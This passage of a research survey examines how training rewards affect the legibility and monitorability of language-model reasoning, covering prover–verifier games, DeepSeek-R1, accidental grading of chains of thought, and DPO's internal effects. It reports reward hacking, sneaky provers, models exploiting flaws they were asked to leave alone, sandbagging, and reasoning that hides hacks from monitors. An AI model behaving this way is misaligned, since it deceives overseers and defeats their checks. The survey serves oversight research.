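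The evidence for this decline is weak, as the researchers admit in an appendix. It comes from an earlier pilot with only ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Any effect of the training therefore can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue. Practice should have made the contractors better at spotting errors, which would hide some of the decline, but fatigue could have caused the decline. The paper's abstract presents this result alongside the much better test of the helpful prover, without mentioning the difference in quality.

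### Rewarding only convincingness

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without roles, in which the prover's reward was the verifier's score. They call it "iterative Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. This version is close to RLHF, except that the verifier learned from known answers instead of people's choices, and they retrained it after every round.

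They trained the prover until it solved fewer than 20% of its training problems, at which point it was earning high scores for mostly wrong solutions. They then added samples from the whole run to the verifier's data and started again. In later rounds, the prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse, and with some medium-sized verifiers it eventually went 8,000 steps without collapsing. So the verifier got better at resisting provers trained this way, but not always at resisting sneaky provers trained with the other rewards.

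Human readers showed no significant improvement over three rounds. This result also comes from the flawed pilot, so it is only weak evidence that rewarding convincingness fails to improve legibility. We can't directly compare it with the helpful prover's success, because the two tests used different contractors and time limits.

The collapse in accuracy is easier to interpret because the researchers measured it against known answers. It happened even though the verifier was trained on correct labels, which ordinary reward models lack. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a more extreme case from maths training, in which a model learned to get reward from a trained verifier by writing empty symbols or gibberish. A person would spot that immediately, so a high score from an automatic judge doesn't guarantee that people would find an answer even plausible.

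### Using a second model to explain the answer

The legibility tax might arise because the prover has to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to find the answer and another to rewrite its working as a readable proof. Kim and Lee tried this with open models. They first trained a solver (Llama 2 7B) only for correct answers, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier (Qwen2 1.5B) could check them. They also reproduced the ordinary game with the same models, making some changes to speed up training.

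| Model | Accuracy on grade-school maths |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |

The legibility tax therefore appeared again and was much larger, but the translator almost eliminated it. The size of the tax is uncertain because the verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, a much narrower gap than those that worked for Kirchner and colleagues. Kim and Lee also suggest that the prover may have needed room to reason before writing its proof.

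They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and their own example gives reason to doubt it. The problem asks how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. After eight rounds, the translator writes that 42 books were lent on the first day and 3 × 42 = 126 on the second, then answers 168. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but answers 126. The translations had become shorter and tidier, but both omit the addition that would show which answer is right.

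Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful" because it keeps the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but it can keep the answer without showing how the solver reached it. Even without a translator, the readable steps may not be the ones that influenced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that the text indicated reasonably well which steps had influenced a wrong answer, but gave hardly any indication of which had influenced a right one.

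### Does training for correct answers usually reduce legibility?

Later studies suggest that it sometimes does, though they mostly use language models as the readers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B for correct answers on 40 reasoning tasks. They removed the final answer from the model's reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once from the reasoning alone and once with the question as well. If both attempts gave the same answer, the reasoning counted as sufficient. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. On matrix problems, for example, accuracy could improve while the working shrank to a vague plan.

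Sufficiency and the model's reliance on its reasoning both rose consistently on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On many other tasks, the model could learn to answer just as well without writing any reasoning, so training did little to favour useful reasoning. Adding rewards for sufficiency and reliance improved both and left accuracy about the same. This suggests that a legibility tax is not inevitable, although sufficiency is an easier test than Kirchner and colleagues' because reasoning can pass it without including every step.

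Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, found that training a model to write reasoning that other models could follow lowered its accuracy. They cut the model's reasoning short, had three other models continue it, and rewarded the first model when the others reached its answer, whether or not that answer was correct. This reward alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in Qwen3 14B and 2.2 points in a Phi-4 reasoning model. Adding a reward for correctness at the same time didn't work well, but a separate round of supervised tuning on the answers recovered the loss. Training only for correctness raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points but lowered how often the model acknowledged hints by 1.8 points, which makes its reasoning less faithful but not necessarily less legible.

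Comparisons between finished models suggest a slight trade-off between accuracy and legibility but can't identify the cause. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening parts of solutions by 12 open reasoning models and measured how often the small models finished them correctly. Solutions from more accurate reasoning models tended to help slightly less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking was among the most accurate and ranked first, so high accuracy doesn't rule out helpful reasoning.

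Roytburg and colleagues also scored the solutions with two reward models of the kind used in preference tuning. Among correct solutions, the scores had almost no relationship with how much the reasoning helped the smaller models, so optimising against these reward models would give a model little direct incentive to write reasoning that helps them. This kind of helpfulness does seem relevant to checking in maths, where small models were better at judging solutions from models that scored well on it. On graduate-level science questions, no such relationship remained after allowing for length.

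A reward for legibility doesn't necessarily need a judge. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b to write shorter reasoning, which made its reasoning less readable and less complete. Rewarding the reasoning for being informative about the model's own output recovered about 56% of that loss.

### Harder problems and unknown answers

Kirchner and colleagues tested one model family on easy problems with standard solutions and known answers. Their method needs known answers to train the verifier and to reward the prover. They did not test whether legibility learned on these problems carries over to other subjects. In their game, the prover sends a single message that the verifier can't question. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) argues that this kind of protocol has important theoretical limitations, and studies versions with more messages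 and more provers.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to competition proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict the scores and identify flaws. A second model checked that the flaws were real, because the verifier could otherwise earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing flaws to justify it. The researchers then used the verifier to reward a proof-writing model, which also earned reward for assessing its own proofs honestly. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' scores.

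The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. This shows that a learned judge can improve proofs well beyond grade-school level. But Shao and colleagues did not train a sneaky prover or test whether people could check the proofs more easily. They also started the proof writer from the verifier's weights, so the two were the same size. Kirchner and colleagues found that their prover's solutions became hard to follow when its verifier was as large as the prover.

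The game relies on checking an answer being easier than finding one, because the verifier only has to follow each step. On hard questions, though, a weaker verifier can also lack the knowledge to judge those steps. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model that hadn't been trained for the task questioned another model before accepting or rejecting its answer. Its verdicts on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, were little better than chance because it lacked this knowledge.

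## Rewards applied to the written reasoning: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 4 and OpenAI

The prover in Kirchner and colleagues' game wrote a single text that had to solve the problem and convince a checker. Reasoning models usually write a long chain of thought, then a shorter answer for the user. A developer can reward only the answer, or both the reasoning and the answer. Rewarding the reasoning can make it easier to read, but it can also train the model to leave things out. Which effect occurs seems to depend mainly on whether the reward for the answer favours something that the reward for the reasoning penalises.

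### How DeepSeek made R1's reasoning readable

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-R1*. The first, R1-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and its reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning appeared between the required tags. Its score on AIME 2024, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the two main languages in the base model's training data. The text after the reasoning gave only the final result, so it didn't help much.

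For R1, the researchers returned to the base model and began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand rewritten examples. To make these examples, they sampled R1-Zero's reasoning on many problems and kept the traces that were readable and reached the right answer. Annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote more, using the annotators' versions as a guide. The language model also translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question and turned each trace into a tidy solution, with instructions not to add steps. People then checked the results.

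Guo and colleagues say that their motivation was "primarily product-driven". Users find reasoning more engaging in the first person, so R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. The researchers acknowledge that this style may "elicit unwarranted trust from users". Changing "we" to "I" may make reasoning more plausible, but it doesn't help anyone find a mistake. The same rewriting also translated the reasoning into a language that the reader understands, which does make mistakes easier to find.

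The next stage was reinforcement learning with an extra reward for sticking to one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

In training DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a language reward to the reward for a correct answer. It equals the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so a chain of 1,000 words with 150 in the wrong language earns 0.85. This is a fixed rule that doesn't involve anyone's preferences, although the researchers justify it by saying that people prefer the result. It also covers only one part of readability, since a muddled argument entirely in the target language earns the full 1.0.

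Guo and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward to measure how much the reward reduced performance. The model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept language consistency stable, left maths scores about the same, and slightly lowered coding scores. This is the cleanest estimate of how much performance the reward sacrificed, and the loss looks small.

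The scores of the full-size models at each stage are harder to interpret:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Outcome-based reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Base model after SFT on the rewritten examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Dev1 after rewards for correctness and language | 74.0% | 70.7% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Base model after SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 62.1% |
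| R1 | Dev3 after more reinforcement learning, including preference rewards | 79.8% | 71.5% | 87.6% |

Dev1 scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, but it had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so the drop doesn't by itself show that readability reduces accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of rewritten examples. The finished R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and much better on coding competitions, but scored about 4 points lower on GPQA and 9 points lower on a Chinese maths olympiad. Making the reasoning readable may have lowered R1's scores on these harder science and maths questions, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

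The researchers also selected the 800,000 examples partly for readability. They kept only reasoning examples with correct answers, and discarded chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. So even the supervised stages favoured reasoning written in a particular style.

### What R1's preference rewards judged

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last stage of R1's training, with two reward models that scored different parts of the output. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to minimise interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the whole response so that it would also catch risks or biases in the reasoning.

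DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times, with the two answers in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers to avoid rewarding length. For harmlessness, they used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

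The rewards from these models applied only during the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

R1's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose by more than 25 points in this last stage. The judge in that test was also given only the final answer, so we can't infer anything about the reasoning from the improvement. The harmlessness reward could have changed the reasoning directly, but Guo and colleagues don't report an experiment that isolates its effect.

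### Reading the reasoning of finished models

R1's training made its reasoning look tidier, but reasoning models can still be hard to follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 of them and found that most, apart from the Claude models, wrote some illegible reasoning and then returned to readable final answers, so a person who saw only the answers would not notice the problem. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions.

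It isn't clear whether the illegible parts help the model reach the right answer. When the researchers made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that it had relied on the rest. But when they sampled many responses to the same question, the more legible ones were no more or less likely to be right. Some of the illegible text may be useful computation in an unfamiliar form, and some may be a leftover from training with no function.

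People also don't necessarily favour the reasoning traces that work best for training a model. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) fine-tuned small models on R1's traces, on summaries of them, on explanations written afterwards, or on traces generated by an algorithm and known to be correct. The models trained on R1's own traces performed best, but 100 participants rated those traces the least interpretable of the four kinds. These ratings are only a rough guide to legibility, because they measure how easy a trace seems to follow, and a summary can seem clear because it leaves out the step that went wrong.

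Outcome-based training doesn't always make reasoning less useful to a reader. Xiong and colleagues found early gains in monitorability, which coincided with less varied responses and with the model attending more to the prompt in its reasoning and answer. Training on excessively hard tasks produced almost no gain, and allowing longer reasoning during training sometimes reduced the gain even when it raised the model's scores. A developer who uses hard problems and long reasoning to get the highest accuracy may therefore do little to make the reasoning more useful to a reader.

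### Why OpenAI decided not to reward the reasoning

Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI said it could not train user preferences or compliance with its policies onto the chain of thought of o1, its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) argued that developers might one day use the chain of thought to check whether a model was, for example, trying to manipulate a user, but only if the model could write its reasoning in unaltered form. OpenAI also decided not to show users the raw reasoning, partly because it might be objectionable and partly for competitive reasons.

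The decisions to show users the raw reasoning and to train its style depend on each other. A company that shows the reasoning has a commercial motive to make it polite and engaging, as DeepSeek did. If the reasoning is hidden, the company can leave it rough, but users can't use it to check the answer.

In a later post on evaluating monitorability, OpenAI gave two reasons to expect unrewarded reasoning to be informative. Training doesn't penalise anything the model writes there, so it doesn't teach the model to leave out thoughts that would look bad. Reinforcement learning also favours the reasoning that best helps the model reach a high-reward answer, so the reasoning should include the considerations that affected the answer. The second reason is weaker for easy questions, which a model may be able to answer without writing anything down.

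Neither reason implies that the reasoning will be legible. R1-Zero had no reward for the content of its reasoning either, and its reasoning was hard to read. OpenAI's policy is mainly meant to protect faithfulness, while DeepSeek's changes were mainly meant to improve readability.

### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026) proposes a way to predict when a reward on the reasoning will do harm. It splits the total reward into two terms:

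$$R = R_{\text{output}}(o) + R_{\text{CoT}}(z)$$

Here *o* is the final output and *z* is the chain of thought. The effect of training depends on how the two terms relate:

- They are **in conflict** if the reasoning that helps the model earn the output reward is also reasoning that the second term penalises. The framework predicts that the chain of thought will become less useful for oversight.
- They are **orthogonal** if the second term concerns something that makes little difference to the first. The framework predicts little effect on oversight.
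- They are **aligned** if the second term rewards the model for writing down what it needs to earn the first. The framework predicts an improvement.

An invented example shows why conflict between rewards is harmful. A coding model can't solve a problem, but it can cheat by writing code that passes the tests without doing the task. Passing the tests earns 1 point, and a second reward subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning discusses cheating.

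| Response | Reward for the output only | With the penalty on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and discusses it in the reasoning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without discussing it | 1 | 1 |

With only the output reward, the model gains nothing by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning, but once the penalty is added, silent cheating scores highest. Raising the penalty to 2 points would make an honest failure score better than open cheating, but silent cheating would still beat both. The fix is to stop the tests from rewarding cheating.

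In experiments that trained language models with these kinds of rewards, in-conflict rewards did make the reasoning less useful for oversight. They were also hard to optimise, so a small amount of conflicting pressure may not have much effect.

DeepSeek's language reward looks roughly orthogonal, because a model can describe a shortcut in English as easily as in a mixture of English and Chinese. Its harmlessness reward is harder to classify. If the model has to discuss a dangerous request to recognise and refuse it, penalising that discussion conflicts with the goal of a good refusal. If harmful reasoning usually leads to harmful answers, the two goals are mostly compatible.

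The same reward can also belong to different categories on different tasks. Suppose human raters see the reasoning and dislike any mention of deferring to the user. On arithmetic problems, this might not matter. On questions where the output reward favours agreeing with the user, as some of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested do, the model would get the most reward by agreeing and giving some other reason. Something very similar happened in the Math Book experiment, where the reward model favoured right answers but penalised the model for admitting how it had got them.

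### The Google run

Google has published one of the few measurements of this effect from a large developer. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which the reward could depend on the model's reasoning, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards to estimate the effect of training on chains of thought.

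During training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in relative terms, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the solution features track the number of hacks reasonably well, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end. On this estimate, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that hacking was declining slightly.

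Most hacks were still mentioned at the end, so the reasoning remained useful for detecting hacking, but it had become a poor guide to whether the problem was getting better or worse. The 61% drop in hacking-related words overstates the loss, because a hack can still be mentioned using fewer of these words.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is much more informative than a single run, in which a model might stop mentioning hacks simply because they had become routine. It supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. But the evidence is still two small-scale runs, and silent hacking could have increased while mentions stayed constant if hacking became more common overall.

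This result fits the framework well, because the reward for passing the task favoured hacking and any reward that penalised talk of hacking would have conflicted with it. It also has an advantage over the Math Book experiment as evidence about ordinary training, because nobody designed the run to create a conflict.

### Rewards that never see the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training can make a model's reasoning less open even when the judge sees only the output, for two reasons. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, because the reasoning influences the answer that follows. When that answer earns a reward, training reinforces the reasoning along with the answer.

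The researchers tested a fix for each of these problems, and together the fixes gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward judged only the final answer, so it is the kind of training these results concern. Leaving the reasoning out of that reward was a sensible precaution, but R1's reasoning could still have picked up habits from answers that users like.

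The penalty for drifting from the reference model may be another indirect source of pressure. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning. The reasoning matched what the model did in the run without a drift penalty, but not in the run with one.

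A possible explanation is that the penalty applies to every token, including those in the reasoning. The reference model would rarely write that it was about to exploit a flaw, so the penalty discourages the trained model from writing this, while the reward for exploiting the flaw can outweigh the penalty for changing the code. The comparison covers only two runs, and the researchers call it preliminary. The result is worth checking further because the RLHF objective normally includes the same penalty. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, a small drift penalty helped keep solutions readable, so the penalty might make reasoning both more legible and less faithful.

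### OpenAI's accidentally graded reasoning

OpenAI had a policy against rewarding the chain of thought, but in 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally broken it. A new automated system searched its past training runs and found that some graders, the language models whose scores feed into the reward, had been able to read the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, this affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, but not the newer GPT-5.5.

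OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy because it still expects enough such pressure to do damage. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examines the evidence in more detail in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft and added information in response to its questions.

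OpenAI relied on two main pieces of evidence. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave. It also tracked a monitorability score during the affected stages, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

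The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tests how well another model can detect things about a response by reading its reasoning. Like the cue tests, some of its tests involve changing the prompt and checking the reasoning for signs of the change. Others concern how an answer was produced or a property of the outcome. Longer reasoning typically scores higher.

The Redwood reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI and writes that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. These tests would probably have detected a large effect on monitorability but might have missed a small, specific one.

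The reviewer's example is a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected responses and gets a lower reward each time. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of responses, so this would happen in about 1.5 of every 100,000 responses. (The review's figure is ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning those goals, but the penalties would be far too rare to change the average reward noticeably, and the monitorability score would not change if the model's reasoning otherwise stayed the same.

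Whether such a rare penalty could matter depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret. The reviewer guesses that the run might have used ten trillion tokens. If so, and if access to the reasoning changed the reward in 1% of the affected responses, those responses would contain about 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. The comparison between graders could not rule out a 1% effect, because graders that couldn't read the reasoning may have disagreed with one another more than 1% of the time when their prompts differed slightly.

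OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately rewarded properties of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident. In all but one of them, the number of affected responses was larger than in any of the released models, and the training still didn't change the property much. The reviewer finds this compelling for the properties that OpenAI tested. But models could learn to stop mentioning rare and undesirable goals much faster or slower than they learn to sound confident.

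The reviewer thinks there is only about a 3% chance that such mentions were suppressed. Even if they were, the reasoning would probably still reveal a plan to do something harmful, because the model would need to work out how to do it. The main loss would be evidence of the model's inclinations before it had an opportunity to act on them. Supervised training on the outputs of earlier models, and the spread of habits from answers to reasoning, may well affect monitorability more than the accident did.

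Anthropic has made the same mistake as OpenAI. The review reports that 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exposed the reasoning to the reward. An earlier post, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, criticised Anthropic for this and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding it. It also pointed out that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on the reasoning being monitorable. Outsiders evidently can't tell from a model's outputs whether its developer has rewarded its reasoning, and until recently developers couldn't always tell either.

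OpenAI has started to publish a related measurement of how well models can control the form or content of their reasoning when asked to. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, who run this test at OpenAI, consider the ability an early warning sign, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request is less likely to learn to misrepresent it. They found the ability too weak to be a major risk at the time, but warned that direct pressure on the reasoning could still reduce monitorability. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally score higher on this test than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of any current model in October 2026.

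### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

If some rewards make reasoning less open, others might make it more open. One approach is to reward the model when a judge can tell from its reasoning what it did. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a language model reads the reasoning without the final answer and predicts whether a particular outcome occurred. A separate call to the same language model checks the answer without seeing the reasoning.

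The reward is +4 if the judge correctly predicts that the outcome occurred, 0 if it correctly predicts that it didn't, and −2 if its prediction is wrong. This strongly favours disclosure, but if the outcome is "sandbagging", or deliberately giving a wrong answer, a model gets 4 points for doing it openly and none for answering correctly. There is no separate reward for accuracy, and the researchers warn that their method doesn't guarantee that the model will stay accurate.

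Anwar and colleagues avoid choosing an outcome in advance. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, they reward a chain of thought for making the model's own output more predictable, whatever that output is. For each prompt *x*, the model writes *n* chains of thought with their outputs. The reward for chain of thought *z_i* and output *o_i* is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar p_i}, \qquad \bar p_i = \frac{p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in}}{n}$$

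where *p_ik* is the probability that the model gives output *o_i* after prompt *x* and reasoning *z_k*, and |*o_i*| is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other samples' reasoning. On average, this estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning tells us about the output beyond what the prompt already does.

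Suppose a model writes four chains of thought, and one leads it to the single-token answer B. The probability of B is 0.8 after that chain, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If B had the same probability after all four chains, the reasoning would carry no information about the choice and the reward would be 0.

The reward does not depend on whether B is right or whether a person could follow the argument. A model could even earn it by inventing a private code, such as opening with a certain phrase whenever it was going to answer B. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising changes from the original model in the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. The original model would not have answered B just because of that phrase, so a model that gave the phrase this new meaning would be penalised. They also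 ignore differences among the most informative quarter of the samples, so that training concentrates on the rest.

This penalty leaves the model two ways to earn more reward. It can keep its behaviour and disclose it, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or it can change both its reasoning and its behaviour, which they call replacement. The training doesn't inherently favour either, so a model that had been cheating on tests might start to mention the cheating or might stop cheating.

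One experiment used a version of Qwen2.5 7B that often failed hidden programming tests. Its reasoning rarely revealed this because the model had previously been trained against a monitor. The table shows how well a fixed monitor could identify cheating solutions from the reasoning alone.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Cheating solutions caught | Other solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1.4% | 2.9% |
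| Informative reasoning, no penalty for new meanings | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Informative reasoning with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, the monitor caught far more cheating and raised few false alarms, though it still missed more than 60% of the cheating. The model also had the highest rate of genuinely correct programs among the versions compared. Length explains little of the improvement, because the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating by a model that was rewarded for writing more and produced reasoning of about the same length.

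In the experiment with gpt-oss-120b's shortened reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna scored how complete and how understandable the reasoning was, each from 0 to 4, and the researchers combined the two scores. Training for brevity had lowered the average on GPQA from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broader set of exam questions, but only 24% on AIME.

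These recoveries are small in absolute terms, since 56% of the loss on GPQA is less than 0.2 points on a four-point scale. The scores also came from a language model, so a person might not notice the difference. Anwar and colleagues also report gains in models whose reasoning had not been damaged earlier. On three benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting unsafe behaviour from these models' reasoning after the models received this training.

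The method helps less on questions where the model always gives the same answer. If every chain of thought for 17 × 24 leads to 408, the answer is equally predictable after clear or muddled working, and neither gets much reward. The method can make reasoning a better guide to which of several things a model will do, but a reader who wants to know whether 408 is correct still needs working they can check.

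## What preference fine-tuning changes inside a model, and whether it is harder to interpret

Researchers can also study a model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it turns a prompt into an answer, without relying on anything it writes. If preference tuning made activations harder to interpret, overseers would lose a way to check models whose written reasoning they don't trust.

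Preference tuning could make a model harder to interpret in at least three ways. It might change so many parts of the model that nobody can locate the change. It might stop tools built for the base model from working. Or it might spread computation over more parts, so that each behaviour takes longer to trace. Current evidence suggests that preference tuning makes small changes in a great many places and that most of the tools still work afterwards, and there is little sign that computation becomes more spread out. But most studies compare a base model with a finished chat model, and only a few isolate the preference stage.

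### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model from 2019. They did no supervised fine-tuning first, so any changes were due to DPO.

GPT-2 has 24 layers. Each layer reads a running set of numbers for every token, called the residual stream, and adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens. A block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then adds

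$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

where *x* is the residual stream. The key vector *k_i* determines when neuron *i* responds, the value vector *v_i* is what it adds, and *m_i* is how active it is. The activation function *g* leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into numbers close to zero.

To find the neurons behind toxic text, the researchers trained a probe to recognise toxicity from the model's activations, using about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or harmless. The probe correctly classified 94% of comments it hadn't been trained on. They then looked for value vectors pointing in the same direction as the probe. Translated into words, these vectors corresponded to swear words, sexual terms and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305,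 which shows that they affect what the model writes.

For DPO, the researchers prompted GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred text was the model's usual continuation, and the rejected text was one they had steered towards toxicity. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208.

The toxic neurons remained after tuning, but they activated less often. Every set of weights in the tuned model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Suppose a prompt gave *k* · *x* = 0.4 for a toxic neuron before tuning, which activated it. If many tiny changes in earlier layers together lower this by 0.5, to −0.1, the neuron barely activates, even though neither its key nor its value has changed.

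Most of this shift came from neurons that were barely active. Their activations were slightly negative, so a change to their output weights entered the residual stream with its sign reversed. Anyone who inspected the weights without accounting for this would have concluded that the changes had the opposite effect.

Lee and colleagues then undid the tuning by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about where it started, and a standard measure of fluency hardly changed. This is good evidence that DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them.

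The researchers suspect that the changes were so small and widely spread because of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They didn't test this, and the penalty applies to the model's output probabilities, not its weights, so a short training run could explain the changes equally well. The preferred and rejected texts also differed in an unusually simple way. The researchers had used their own toxicity probe to steer the rejected texts, so DPO was pushing against the same direction that they later used to look for its effects. Pairs of answers ranked by people will rarely differ so simply.

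### Toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO works by silencing a few toxic neurons. They studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models using activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with values from a different run and measures the effect. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons that pointed most strongly in the toxic direction to their average activations in the DPO version, and left everything else unchanged.

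| Toxicity score | Before DPO | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | Original with all toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only about 3% in Llama. The rest comes from tiny changes throughout the network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less in the toxic direction and the others contributed more, but toxicity fell because the reductions were larger overall.

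Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that helped into four groups, by whether each one points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative. Patching all four groups reproduces most or all of DPO's effect (last column). But together the groups include every neuron that helped, about 239,000 in Llama, so this hardly narrows down where the change is.

The change can mostly be described as a direction, but it can't be traced to one part of the model. The researchers took 55% of the neurons in each original model and altered their activations by 1%, with the sign depending on which way each neuron pointed. This made all four models at least as non-toxic as DPO had, without any training, though their text matched real Wikipedia passages a little less well (a score of 0.196 for Llama, compared with 0.221 after DPO). A single direction may not work as well for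 every behaviour. When the researchers represented toxicity in GPT-2 with three directions instead of one, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another.

### The heads that carry a user's opinion

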